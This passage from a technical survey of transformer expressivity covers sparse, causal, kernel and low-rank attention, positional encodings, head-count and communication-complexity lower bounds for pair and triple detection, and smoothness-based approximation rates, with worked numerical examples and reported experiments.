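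2. There is a path through all $n$ tokens on which each token attends directly to the one before it, in at least one of the $p$ patterns.
3. After some finite number of layers, every token has received information from every other token, directly or through intermediaries.

The theorem is otherwise the same as Yun and colleagues' 2019 theorem with positional encodings. The third condition is also necessary, because a token's output cannot depend on another token whose information never reaches it. The proof uses the first two conditions to pass information along in sequence.

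Patterns that meet the conditions can differ greatly in how much computation they need and in their speed. The table compares four of them for 1,024 tokens. A connection is a pair of tokens for which a head computes a score.

| Pattern | Connections per layer | Layers until all tokens have information about all others |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1,048,576 | 1 |
| Window of 16 tokens on each side | 33,520 | 64 |
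| Segments of 32 tokens | about 33,000 | 2 |
| Ring with a relay token | 5,116 | 2 |

The segment pattern alternates between layers where each token attends to its own segment and layers where it attends to itself and the last token of every segment. In the ring, each token attends to itself, its two neighbours and a relay token, which attends to every token, so the number of connections grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $n^2$.

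A relay can connect distant tokens in two layers. Suppose three tokens hold the bits $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and each attends only to itself and to a relay that holds 0. With positional encodings, a feed-forward layer can first multiply the bits by 1, 2 and 4. In the first attention layer, the relay averages all four entries and obtains $(x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_3)/4$. In the second, token 1 puts almost all its weight on the relay and receives this number. The input $(1, 0, 1)$ gives 1.25, which no other input produces. Token 1's vector therefore determines $x_3$, although tokens 1 and 3 never attend to each other.

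*Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) proved universality for every pattern that contains such a star, with one global token at its centre. The BigBird model adds a local window and random connections. A star with three or more ordinary tokens does not meet the second condition above on its own, since every path between ordinary tokens passes through the centre. The two theorems therefore cover different patterns.

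The selective shift of the original proof needs the maximum and minimum of all tokens, which an ordinary token in a star graph cannot obtain. Zaheer and colleagues instead process the tokens in order. The positional encoding puts each token in its own range of values, with the global token above them all. In phase $k$, token $k$ increases by a multiple of its difference from the global token. The global token then increases by a multiple of the difference between the largest and smallest entries in the sequence. After phase $k$ its value encodes the first $k$ tokens, so after all $n$ phases it encodes the whole input. Further layers pass this code to all the tokens.

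This takes far more than two layers, but no more than the original construction needed with full attention. For $d = 4$, $n = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula of Yun, Chang and colleagues gives 90,002 attention layers for the relay pattern, compared with 100,001 for full attention. The feed-forward lookup is the same size in both cases.

Cheng and colleagues later removed most of the conditions by applying their test of token distinguishability. Connectivity is enough, and the attention pattern doesn't need a path through all the tokens, a repeating cycle or a star. The model needs only as many attention layers as it takes to connect every pair of tokens, so two are enough for the relay pattern.

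A sparse pattern can also supply information about order. Without positional encodings, full attention treats all orders alike, whereas with a sliding window the only remaining symmetry is that reversing the input reverses the output. Large random patterns almost always have no symmetry. In that case, Cheng and colleagues' result gives universality without positional encodings, but only in average error, which ignores inputs with repeated tokens.

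Sparse attention thus keeps the information and saves computation, but universality does not predict which pattern will work best in training. Yun, Chang and colleagues trained small models to copy a sequence of 127 symbols. With two attention layers, the alternating segment pattern reached 96% accuracy and the relay pattern 30%. With four layers, they reached 100% and 84%. The relay pattern may do worse because all information from beyond a token's neighbours has to fit into the relay's single vector. On a language-modelling benchmark, where nearby words matter more, the relay pattern was one of the two best.

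### Causal masks

Decoders use a causal mask, under which token $i$ attends only to tokens 1 to $i$. This pattern fails the third condition. Yun, Chang and colleagues use the case $n = 2$ to show that the condition is necessary. The first token never attends to the second, so the first output cannot depend on the second token, whatever the weights. Adding layers does not help, because information never moves from later positions to earlier ones.

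The network can therefore approximate only prefix-causal targets, whose output at position $i$ depends only on the first $i$ tokens. A running total is prefix-causal, but reversing a sequence is not, because the first output would have to equal the last token. The last position can attend to every token, so a causal network can still compute a label for the whole input there.

*Sessa* (2026) proves that causal transformers with rotary position encodings and adapters are universal within this smaller class, meaning that they can approximate every continuous prefix-causal target on a compact set of fixed-length inputs.

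The causal mask hides later tokens but adds some information about order. Even without positional encodings, masked attention can give the two occurrences of "dog" in "dog bites dog" different outputs, because the first attends only to itself, while the second also attends to "bites". If "dog" is 0 and "bites" is 1, equal weights give averages of 0, 1/2 and 1/3 at the three positions, so the two occurrences of "dog" get 0 and 1/3. The mask also removes almost half of the attention scores for long sequences.

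### Kernels and low-rank attention

Another way to save computation is to replace the exponential in softmax with a different positive function $\kappa$, called a kernel. A head then returns

$$\frac{\sum_j \kappa(q_i, k_j)\,v_j}{\sum_j \kappa(q_i, k_j)}.$$

Standard attention uses $\kappa(x,y) = \exp(x^\top y)$. If instead $\kappa(x,y) = \varphi(x)^\top\varphi(y)$, where $\varphi$ returns $m$ numbers, the numerator becomes

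$$\sum_j \kappa(q_i,k_j)\,v_j^\top = \varphi(q_i)^\top \sum_j \varphi(k_j)\,v_j^\top.$$

The sum on the right is the same for every query, so the layer computes it once. For 4,096 tokens and $m = 256$, the head computes about a million features each for the queries and the keys, instead of 17 million scores.

Cheng and colleagues give two conditions on the kernel. It must be analytic, and scaling up the keys must make one of any two tokens dominate the other. Formally, for every nonzero $x$, any two different nonzero vectors $y_1$ and $y_2$, and almost every matrix $W$,

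$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\kappa(x, tWy_1)}{\kappa(x, tWy_2)} = 0 \text{ or } \infty.$$

For softmax, this ratio is $\exp(t\,x^\top W(y_1 - y_2))$, which tends to 0 or infinity unless $x^\top W(y_1 - y_2)$ is zero. With $x = W = 1$, $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 2$, the ratio is $e^{-t}$, or about 0.00005 at $t = 10$. The kernel $1 + (x^\top y)^2$ fails the test because its ratio at the same values is $(1+t^2)/(1+4t^2)$, which tends to 1/4.

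If its kernel passes the test, a network with a single attention layer is a universal approximator of permutation equivariant functions in average error. The Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$ passes. The kernel of Performer, a fast design that builds $\varphi$ from exponentials of random projections, passes with probability one.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A constant kernel fails them because its ratio is always 1, yet the plain average it produces is enough for Sumformer. Sumformer uses a feed-forward layer to transform the tokens before attention averages them, whereas Cheng and colleagues require the attention layers to separate the inputs on their own. They also note that the early linear attention of Katharopoulos and colleagues (2020) is not analytic. Cheng and colleagues' general theorem could still apply to it, but they leave open how many attention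 layers it would need.

Low-rank attention reduces the number of keys instead. Linformer multiplies the $n$ columns of $X$ by two learned $n$-by-$k$ matrices $E$ and $F$, so each query attends to $k$ mixtures of tokens instead of $n$ tokens:

$$W_V X F\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left[(W_K X E)^\top W_Q X\right].$$

Cheng and colleagues proved that Linformer is universal for all continuous targets, not only permutation equivariant ones. The case $k = 1$ shows how it encodes order. Softmax has only one score to normalise, so it always returns 1 and the head adds $W_V X F$ to every token. With three one-bit tokens, $W_V = 1$ and $F = (1, 2, 4)^\top$, every token receives $x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_3$, the binary code of the input. Linformer thus keeps information and order while saving computation. However, $E$ and $F$ have one row for each position, so the weights only fit a particular input length. Kernel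 attention works at any length but still needs positional encodings to represent order.

### Position inside the attention scores

Yun and colleagues add positional encodings to the input. Many models instead use relative encodings, which change the attention scores according to the distance between two tokens. The language model T5 adds a learned number $b_{i-j}$ to the score of positions $i$ and $j$. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to their distance. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so position affects their dot product only through the distance between them.

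Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect*, proved that transformers with such encodings are not universal approximators in worst-case error. Their proof uses an input of $n$ identical tokens. Suppose every token has the value vector $v$ and the position-dependent weights for token $i$ are $a_{1i}, \dots, a_{ni}$. Softmax makes them sum to one, so the head returns

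$$\sum_j a_{ji}\,v = v\sum_j a_{ji} = v.$$

With three tokens, the weights could be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at the first position and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at the last, but both weighted averages are $v$. The feed-forward layer is the same for all tokens, so identical tokens remain identical through any number of blocks. If the target is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, the network's best output on this input is 0.5 everywhere. Multiplying the target by a large enough number makes the error as large as desired.

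The failure occurs because the weights sum to one and position enters only through them. Abbasi and Hooshmand attribute it to translation invariance, meaning that the scores depend only on distances, but the argument holds for any scores, including ones that depend on absolute position.

Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré make this exact in an appendix to *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*. Their target is a normalised clock, which outputs $i/n$ at position $i$. The network may know $n$, use a causal mask, and choose its weights by any rule involving position, even with negative weights, as long as they sum to one. On an input of identical tokens it still outputs a single number $b$ everywhere. The clock runs from $1/n$ to 1, so the error at one end or the other is at least

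$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

This is 0.25 for two tokens, 0.45 for ten and 0.495 for a hundred. Over all lengths, the worst-case error is at least 1/2, even if each length has its own network. The constant output $(1 + 1/n)/2$ achieves the bound at each length $n$, so including position in the scores does no better than a constant for this target.

Both results concern worst-case error. Inputs made of identical tokens fill no volume, so they do not affect the average error, and relative encodings can still give universality when error is measured that way. For example, very negative biases can keep each token from attending to anything more than one position before it. The resulting sparse pattern connects all tokens and has no symmetry, so Cheng and colleagues' result applies. The loss of worst-case universality still matters for text, where tokens come from a finite vocabulary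 and repeat.

Luo and colleagues repair the design by multiplying the softmax weights entry by entry by a learned matrix $C$ that depends only on the tokens' relative positions, so the weights no longer have to sum to one. For instance, suppose softmax gives equal weights, and $C$ is 1 for a token itself and all earlier tokens and 0 for later ones. Three copies of a nonzero vector $v$ then produce $v/3$, $2v/3$ and $v$, so the positions can be told apart. Luo and colleagues proved that the repaired network is universal in average error. More generally, a form of attention is sufficient for universality if it can imitate a simple form of softmax attention and, with other parameters, can give every position a different sum of attention weights.

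The repair adds $2n-1$ parameters per head. In a 151-million-parameter language model, it added about 4,000 parameters and lowered test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 24.0 to 23.2. Luo and colleagues also trained three-layer encoders to output the position of each token in random sequences of 128 tokens. T5-style encodings stayed below 60% accuracy, while the repaired version reached 100%. The theorem does not explain this gap by itself, because a random sequence almost never consists of one repeated token. The result is better evidence of what three-layer models learned than of what deeper ones could represent.

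Decoders can still acquire absolute position in other ways. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* that causal models with no positional encoding are competitive with standard ones, and that their internal vectors contain approximate positions. They suggest that causal attention lets the model estimate how many tokens come before each position. A special start token makes this easy, which is why Furuya and colleagues exclude it from their theorem. If the start token holds 1 in some coordinate and all other tokens hold 0, an equal-weight head returns $1/i$ at position $i$.

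*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces absolute position in trained RoPE models to two sources. One is the causal mask, which gives the softmax denominator more terms at later positions. The other is the first token, which attends only to itself and leaves a trace available to later tokens. Replacing the start token's embedding removed 40% of the first-token component at early positions.

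Other designs put position into the token vectors deliberately. The construction in *Sessa* writes a different number into the hidden vector at each position. *StableMask* (2024) changes the normalisation so that the weights on real tokens sum to less than one. With equal scores the sum at position $i$ is

$$\frac{i}{i + \sum_{j=i}^{n-1} e^{-j\gamma}},$$

which for $n = 3$ and $\gamma = 1$ gives 0.67, 0.94 and 1. A feed-forward layer can convert these sums into positions.

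RoPE alone keeps some information about order, but only over a limited range when precision is finite. Jerad, Svete and colleagues proved in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) that strictly periodic rotations would let a model recognise patterns such as "every third position" at any length. Conventional RoPE angles never repeat exactly, and instead let the model look back a fixed number of positions, up to a bound that depends on the precision.

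### Limits on cheap replacements

The more efficient designs above can be universal because their feed-forward layers may be as large as the target requires. With feed-forward layers of ordinary size, these designs cannot always replace full attention. Zaheer and colleagues give the example of replacing each of $n$ unit vectors with the vector in the sequence furthest from it. One full attention layer can do this because it compares every pair. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, any sparse pattern with roughly $n$ connections per layer needs nearly $n$ layers. The networks in this result have no hidden feed-forward units, so the bound does not contradict universality with two attention layers and a very large feed-forward lookup.

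*Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, September 2026) extends the limit to every fast algorithm, sparse or not. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm for certain logic problems is much faster than trying all possibilities. If all values lie between 0 and 1, an algorithm that always outputs 0.5 has an error of at most 0.5. The paper proves that no algorithm running in time $n^{2-q}$, for any fixed $q > 0$, can guarantee a smaller constant error on all inputs. Always outputting zero gives a relative error of 1, and no algorithm this fast can guarantee a smaller constant relative error either.

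The proof turns attention into a test for similar vectors. Given two lists of $n$ binary vectors, it uses one list as queries and the other as keys, so close pairs get high scores. It then adds dummy keys whose scores lie between those of close and distant pairs. The original keys have value 1 and the dummies have value 0, so the output is almost 1 for a query with a close match and almost 0 for a query without one. Any approximation with an error safely below 0.5 is accurate enough to distinguish these cases, so a fast approximation would find close pairs faster than the hypothesis allows.

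The theorem applies when the vectors' dimension grows like $\log n$ and their entries grow like $\sqrt{\log n}$, with large enough constants. If one grows more slowly than this and the other no faster, known algorithms approximate attention very accurately in nearly linear time. Beyond that boundary, even an algorithm that has spent polynomial time organising the keys and values cannot guarantee a useful answer to each new query in time $n^{1-q}$. Nor can it reliably find a small set of keys that receives a constant share of the attention, even when a single key receives that much.

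These bounds apply to methods guaranteed to work on all inputs as $n$ grows. A fast method can still work well on typical text, or be guaranteed to work on inputs with additional structure.

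## What access costs in heads, dimensions and parameters

Attention can satisfy a universality theorem even if it encodes the input in a way that only an enormous feed-forward layer can decode. We can measure how large the decoder must be by fixing the size of the attention layer and asking how many parameters the rest of the network needs.

### Fewer heads than features

Penghao Yu and colleagues answer this question for one family of targets in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*. Each target combines $D$ features of the input, and each feature is a minimum over some of the tokens:

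$$f(X) = F_0(z_1,\dots,z_D), \qquad z_i = \min_{t \in S_i} f_i(x_t).$$

Here $S_i$ contains at least a quarter of the $n$ positions, and $f_i$ and $F_0$ are smooth functions. For example, the sum of the largest and smallest of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 has $D = 2$, because the largest number is $1 - \min_t (1 - x_t)$.

The network has one attention layer with $H$ heads of size $m$. A feed-forward network transforms each token before attention. An extra token collects the results of the heads, and a second feed-forward network with one hidden layer computes the output from these results. The error is the worst case over all inputs.

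If $H = D$, each head can compute one feature. Head $i$ gives token $t$ the score $-f_i(x_t)$, with a penalty for positions outside $S_i$, so a sharp softmax puts almost all the weight on the token in $S_i$ where $f_i$ is smallest. Heads of size 2 are enough, and the network needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-r}$ parameters. The exponent $r$ depends on how hard $f_i$ and $F_0$ are to approximate with ordinary feed-forward networks, but not on the number of tokens.

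If $H < D$, the number of parameters is at least of order $\varepsilon^{-k}$, where

$$k = \frac{\tfrac{1}{4}n - H - D + 1}{(m+1)H + 1} - 1.$$

With two features and one head of size 2, $k$ is $23/4 - 1 = 4.75$ for 100 tokens and $248/4 - 1 = 61$ for 1,000. Halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by about 27 for 100 tokens and by about $2 \times 10^{18}$ for 1,000.

The sum of the largest and smallest numbers is hard to compute with one head. The inputs $(0.9, 0.5, 0.1)$ and $(0.9, 0.5, 0.2)$ have targets 1.0 and 1.1, but a head with scores $20x_t$ returns almost exactly the maximum, 0.89987, for both. The two results differ by only 0.0000005, which the feed-forward network would have to magnify about 200,000 times. Softer scores would preserve more information about the minimum but blur the maximum. A second head with scores $-20x_t$ returns 0.1001 for the first input and 0.2007 for the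 second, and adding the two heads' results gives 1.000 and 1.101.

The proof is a counting argument. If there are fewer heads than features, at least one feature's decisive tokens are not the top-scoring tokens of any head. Yu and colleagues vary the tokens behind this feature at $n/4 - H - D + 1$ positions, choosing from about $1/\varepsilon$ values at each. Each head summarises these tokens in $m + 1$ numbers: the $m$ entries of their weighted average, and their total weight, which determines how the average combines with the rest of the sequence. If we round these $(m+1)H$ numbers to an accuracy of $\varepsilon^{k+1}$, there are fewer possible summaries than inputs, so two inputs must be within about $\varepsilon^{k+1}$ of each other after attention, although their targets differ by at least $3\varepsilon$. The feed-forward network must widen this gap to at least $\varepsilon$, which takes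 a slope of about $\varepsilon^{-k}$. If no weight exceeds 1, a network with one hidden layer needs about $\varepsilon^{-k}$ hidden units to reach that slope.

The lower bound depends on the limit on the weights. Yu and colleagues note that if the weights can grow to about $n^{1/\varepsilon}$, which is $10^{20}$ for 100 tokens and a tolerance of 0.1, then on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(r+1)}$ parameters suffice even with too few heads. Allowing up to five feed-forward layers also weakens the lower bound, reducing its exponent to $k/4$, or about 15 instead of 61 in the example with 1,000 tokens.

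The bound also needs a very small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The number of values the proof can place at each position is closer to $1/(n\varepsilon)$ than to $1/\varepsilon$, so for $n = 1{,}000$ tokens the proof works only when $\varepsilon$ is well below 0.001.

Heads of realistic size weaken the bound further. One head of size 64 gives $k = 2.8$ for two features and 1,000 tokens. With 12 such heads, as in the smaller version of BERT, and 13 features, $k$ is negative below about 3,200 tokens, so the theorem gives no bound. At 100,000 tokens, $k$ reaches 31. The exponential requirement therefore appears when the sequence is much longer than the combined length of the heads' vectors.

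The proof that targets of this form can approximate every continuous function uses a separate feature for every set of $n/4$ positions. For 100 tokens there are about $2 \times 10^{23}$ such sets, so giving each feature its own head is infeasible. The lower bound applies only when $D$ is smaller than $n/4$.

A single head can avoid the bottleneck if its vectors are long enough to give each token its own block of coordinates. The average then preserves the whole input, and the feed-forward network can compute the minima itself. Yu and colleagues give a simple network for the closely related maximum. For each threshold $0, 1/N, 2/N, \dots$, the network adds up the amounts by which the tokens exceed the threshold and caps the total at $1/N$. Thresholds above the maximum contribute nothing, and those more than $1/N$ below it contribute $1/N$ each, so the capped totals sum to within $1/N$ of the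 maximum. For 100 tokens and a tolerance of 0.01, each hidden layer has at most 20,000 units. With five feed-forward layers, the full construction needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(r+1)}$ parameters. But for 1,000 tokens of four numbers each, the head needs size 4,000, compared with 64 or 128 in common models.

### Head counts in trained models

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of head count on a target with four features, the sum of four maxima:

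$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \max_t \, a_i^\top x_t.$$

The tokens were random vectors of four numbers, and the $a_i$ were fixed. One-layer transformers with heads of size 8 were trained on 8,000 sequences and tested on 2,000 others. The table gives the squared error on the test sequences divided by the variance of the target, averaged over several training runs.

| Heads | Error with 8 tokens | Error with 128 tokens |
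|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.0073 | 0.0147 |
| 3 | 0.00069 | 0.0016 |
| 4 | 0.000061 | 0.0000052 |
| 5 | 0.000034 | 0.0000040 |

With up to three heads, longer sequences gave larger errors. Adding a fourth head reduced the error on 128 tokens by a factor of 300, and longer sequences no longer gave larger errors. The error also dropped when the total size of the heads stayed at about 32, so the extra dimensions that each head adds did not cause the drop. When the target had three features, the error dropped at three heads.

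The experiment supports the idea that each feature needs its own head, but the theorem does not explain the jump from three heads to four. With three heads of size 8 and 128 tokens, $k$ is slightly negative, so the lower bound is trivial. Training may have failed to find good weights that exist, or the true requirement may be higher than the theorem shows.

Two-layer models needed only two heads per layer. On 128 tokens, the error was 0.00043 with one head and 0.0000038 with two. This fits a conjecture by Yu and colleagues that the number of layers times the number of heads must be at least $D$ for efficient approximation. They have no proof for more than one layer.

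Yu and colleagues also trained two-layer encoders on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and text passages. The model had to pick the one relevant passage from 8 to 64 candidates, most of them deliberately misleading. With 64 candidates, accuracy on the 28,000 training queries rose from 15% with one head to 58% with four, 93% with eight and 99% with twelve. With eight candidates, four heads were enough for 96%. From about twelve heads on, the number of candidates hardly affected accuracy, which they interpret as a sign of the task's intrinsic number of features.

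A simpler explanation is that each head added 32 dimensions, so models with more heads were also larger and could memorise more. On new queries with 64 candidates, accuracy fell from 13% with one head to 9% with sixteen, and with eight candidates it stayed near 51%. The extra heads helped the models fit the training queries but not answer new ones. An image classification experiment showed a similar pattern, with almost perfect training accuracy and declining test accuracy at high head counts.

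### Averaging over a named subset

Sanford and colleagues isolate the resources attention needs by letting the feed-forward layers compute any function of a token's vector. The only restriction is that every number has $p$ bits. In their sparse averaging task, each token must output the average of the vectors at the $q$ positions it lists.

One head can approximately average the vectors at any $q$ listed positions out of $n$ if its dimension $m$ is at least the dimension of those vectors plus a term of order $q \log n$. Each position gets a fixed key built from random bits, and every list has a query that gives a high score to the listed keys and a slightly lower score to all the others. Scaling up the scores gives each listed token a weight of about $1/q$. With unlimited precision, the factor $\log n$ disappears.

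The sequence length therefore has little effect on the size attention needs. Going from a thousand tokens to a million only doubles $q \log n$. A recurrent network, which reads the tokens one by one and keeps a running summary, must grow in proportion to the length, as must a fully connected network. The recurrent network's summary needs at least order $n$ bits, because the vectors may arrive before the information about which of them to average. In a small experiment, Sanford and colleagues found that attention learned the task from far fewer examples than recurrent or fully connected networks did.

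To prove that $m$ must grow with $q$, Sanford and colleagues use communication complexity, which studies how many bits two people must exchange to compute something together. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a subset of $\{1, \dots, q\}$ and want to know whether the subsets overlap. Any fixed procedure that always gives the right answer needs at least $q$ bits in the worst case. If a small attention head could do sparse averaging, Alice and Bob could use it to answer with fewer bits.

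The input has $2q$ positions for Bob and one token for Alice. For each $i$, Alice lists position $2i$ if $i$ is in her set and position $2i - 1$ if it is not. Bob writes 1 at position $2i$ if $i$ is in his set, and $-1$ everywhere else. The average of Bob's values at the positions Alice lists is $-1$ if the sets do not overlap, and at least $-1 + 2/q$ if they do. For example, let $q = 3$, with Alice holding $\{1, 3\}$ and Bob $\{2, 3\}$. Alice lists positions 2, 3 and 6, where Bob has written $-1$, $-1$ and 1. The average is $-1/3$, so the sets overlap.

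Alice's list affects the head's output only through the vectors computed from her own token. She sends these to Bob, which takes on the order of $mp$ bits, and he computes the average. Since $q$ bits are necessary, $mp$ must be at least of order $q$.

*Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) applies the same method to a different task, testing whether two strings of bits are equal. In that paper's setting, a transformer with $p$ bits of precision can be simulated with $2p$ bits of communication, so comparing two 32-bit strings requires at least 16 bits of precision.

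### Pairs are cheap and triples are not

In pair detection, each token $x_i$ is a whole number, and the output at position $i$ is 1 if some token $x_j$ satisfies $x_i + x_j = 0 \pmod M$. In triple detection, the output is 1 if some two tokens $x_j$ and $x_k$ satisfy $x_i + x_j + x_k = 0 \pmod M$.

A single head of size 3 can detect pairs. Its scores use the identity

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

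with $\alpha = 2\pi x_i/M$ and $\beta = 2\pi x_j/M$. The right-hand side is a dot product of two vectors of length 2, one computed from each token. It equals 1 exactly when the pair matches. The third coordinate gives a blank token a high score as well, so that it receives the attention when there is no match. If matching tokens have value 1 and the blank token has value 0, the output is about 0 without a match and at least 1/2 with one.

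The scores have to be large. With $M = 1{,}000$, a near miss has a cosine of 0.99998, so the head must multiply the cosines by several hundred thousand for softmax to give the near miss negligible weight. The number of bits this takes grows only with $\log M$.

For triples, Sanford and colleagues proved that a single attention layer fails whenever

$$mpH \le \frac{c\,n}{\log\log n}$$

for some constant $c$, provided that $M > n$ and $n$ is large enough. The heads, their size or their precision must therefore grow almost in proportion to the input.

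The reason is again a communication argument, which a small case illustrates. Let $M = 100$, let the first token be 1, and let Alice and Bob hold subsets of $\{1, \dots, 40\}$. Alice writes a token $i + 1$ for each $i$ in her set, Bob writes $98 - i$ for each $i$ in his, and both fill their remaining positions with 1. If both hold 5, the input contains 6 and 93, and $1 + 6 + 93 = 100$. A triple that includes the first token sums to a multiple of 100 only when it comes from a shared element in this way, so triple detection at that token reveals whether the sets overlap.

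Each head's output is a ratio of two sums over all tokens, so Alice's tokens affect it only through her share of each sum. She can send Bob these partial sums as $m + 1$ numbers per head, which takes on the order of $mpH$ bits, allowing for rounding. Answering the question requires about $n/2$ bits, one for each possible element, so the partial sums contain too few bits to describe her set.

The argument does not apply to pair detection because the query already contains one member of the pair, so the head only has to match it with the other. For triples, the query contains one member, and the head would also have to match the other two with each other, but it adds each token's contribution separately.

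The bound matters less for current models than its form suggests. A layer of the largest GPT-3 model has 96 heads of size 128. At 16 bits per number, $mpH$ is about 197,000, while the input is at most 2,048 tokens long. The theorem therefore does not rule out triple detection for such a layer unless $c$ is large.

Additional structure can also make triples easier to detect. If the two other members of the triple must be neighbours, two layers with a head of size 3 are enough. The first layer computes $x_j + x_{j+1}$ at each position, and the second performs pair detection. If all three members lie within $K$ positions of each other, one layer with a head of size about $K \log n$ suffices. Sanford and colleagues suspect that language has this kind of structure, since a subject, verb and object usually stand close together and a model can link two of them before adding the third. They conjecture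 that without such structure even transformers with many layers cannot detect triples efficiently, and support this with a heuristic argument.

### Attention to pairs of tokens

One remedy lets each token attend to pairs of other tokens, with a score for every triple. *Poly-attention* (2026) traces this design to Clift and colleagues (2020). Sanford and colleagues proved that one such unit detects triples efficiently. The construction in *Fast and Simplex* (2025) needs only seven dimensions. It expresses $\cos(\alpha + \beta + \gamma)$ as a sum of two determinants, each computed from one vector per token, and otherwise works like pair detection.

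For 4,096 tokens, however, there are about 69 billion triples, compared with 17 million pairs. *Strassen attention* reduces the computation by building each triple's score from products of pairs. The construction in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) gives the highest score to the triple whose sum $x_i + x_j + x_k$ is closest to a chosen total $\Sigma$. This works because the square $(x_i + x_j + x_k - \Sigma)^2$ expands into terms that each involve at most two tokens. If all the numbers lie between 1 and $M - 1$, the only multiples of $M$ that three of them can sum to are $M$ and $2M$, so two heads, one for each total, are enough, with eight dimensions.

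Fast approximations also exist for attention that scores every triple. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), one method runs in nearly linear time if the entries of the queries, keys and values grow more slowly than $\sqrt[3]{\log n}$. That condition excludes the cosine construction for triples, which needs very large scores to distinguish a match from a near miss.

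Trained models show the same difference between pairs and triples. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) compares three architectures on triple detection: standard attention, attention to pairs, and a design that stores a vector for every pair of tokens. With more data and more layers, standard attention consistently lagged behind the other two, both of which use on the order of $n^3$ operations. These results fit the conjecture about deep transformers but cannot settle it, because a model can fail in training even if suitable weights exist.

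### What smoothness saves

The bounds so far concern targets that are hard for a particular attention layer to approximate. The exponential layer count in the original theorem comes instead from allowing any continuous target, including ones that aren't smooth. Smoother targets can be approximated with smaller networks, whatever the architecture.

The usual measure of smoothness is the Hölder smoothness $\gamma$. When $\gamma \le 1$, it is the power in the Hölder condition. For larger $\gamma$, the function has derivatives, and the highest of them satisfies a Hölder condition. Jiao and colleagues showed that transformers need at most on the order of $\varepsilon^{-dn/\gamma}$ parameters when $\gamma \le 1$. Lai and Sun extended this to all $\gamma > 0$ in *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with $C^{s,\lambda}$ Targets*, for both average and worst-case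 error.

Lai and Sun also considered how many examples a transformer needs to estimate an unknown target from noisy data. With $N$ examples, the squared error is at most of order

$$N^{-2\gamma/(2\gamma + dn)}(\log N)^2.$$

Apart from the logarithm, this is the minimax rate, the best worst-case rate any method can achieve for targets of this smoothness. The table shows both results for ten tokens of four numbers each, ignoring constants and logarithms.

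| Smoothness $\gamma$ | Factor in parameters to halve the error | Factor in examples to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{12}$ | 2,100,000 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 10 | 16 | 8 |
| 40 | 2 | 2.8 |

At $\gamma = 1$, the targets themselves require millions of times more data, whatever the architecture. The earlier, weaker rate of Jiao and colleagues would have required a factor of $2^{41}$, or about two trillion. Both results assume that training finds the weights with the smallest error on the examples, which neither paper proves.

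In the construction by Lai and Sun, the number of attention parameters does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so the entire growth falls on the feed-forward layers. The constants can still be enormous. For average error, the first attention layer has

$$(3d+1)\binom{s+dn}{dn}$$

heads, where $s$ is the number of derivatives. With ten tokens of four numbers, this is 13 heads for $\gamma = 1$, where $s = 0$, but about 27 billion for $\gamma = 10$, where $s = 9$. The weights may also be very large. The bound on them for worst-case error at $\gamma = 10$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-24}$, whereas the lower bound for too few heads assumed weights of at most 1.

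High smoothness in every direction is a strong assumption. Takakura and Suzuki (2023), in *Approximation and Estimation Ability of Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Functions*, instead let the smoothness vary between input coordinates, so that the target can depend sharply on a few important ones and only gently on the rest. If coordinate $i$ has smoothness $a_i$, one of their two settings combines these values into

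$$\tilde{a} = \left(\sum_i \frac{1}{a_i}\right)^{-1}.$$

If all $dn$ coordinates have the same smoothness $\gamma$, then $\tilde{a} = \gamma/(dn)$, which shrinks as the input grows. If the smoothness values are instead $2, 4, 8, \dots$, the sum of their reciprocals never exceeds 1, so $\tilde{a}$ is at least 1 even with infinitely many coordinates. For targets that treat all positions alike, Takakura and Suzuki proved error rates that depend on the smoothness and not on the input length. They obtained similar rates when the important positions change from one input to another, because attention can estimate which tokens matter and extract them. Text often has this property, since the word that determines an answer can be almost anywhere.

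Smoothness does not directly show how large the queries and keys must be. Jiang and Li (2023), in *Approximation Rate of the Transformer Architecture for Sequence Modeling*, measure this for one layer with one head. They proved that every continuous target on tokens with positional encodings has the form

$$f_t(X) = F\!\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{softmax}\big[\rho(x_t, x_\cdot)\big]_j \, g(x_j)\right),$$

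where $\rho$ gives the score for a pair of tokens and $F$ and $g$ are continuous functions that feed-forward networks can approximate. Attention can only compute scores that are dot products of vectors of length $m$, so it has to approximate $\rho(u,v)$ by a sum of $m$ terms $\phi_k(u)\psi_k(v)$. This is the same problem as approximating a matrix by one of low rank, and the error depends on how fast the singular values of $\rho$ decay. If the $k$-th is at most of order $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1/2$, this part of the average error falls like $m^{-(2\alpha - 1)}$. For $\alpha = 2$, doubling the size of the queries and keys divides it by eight.

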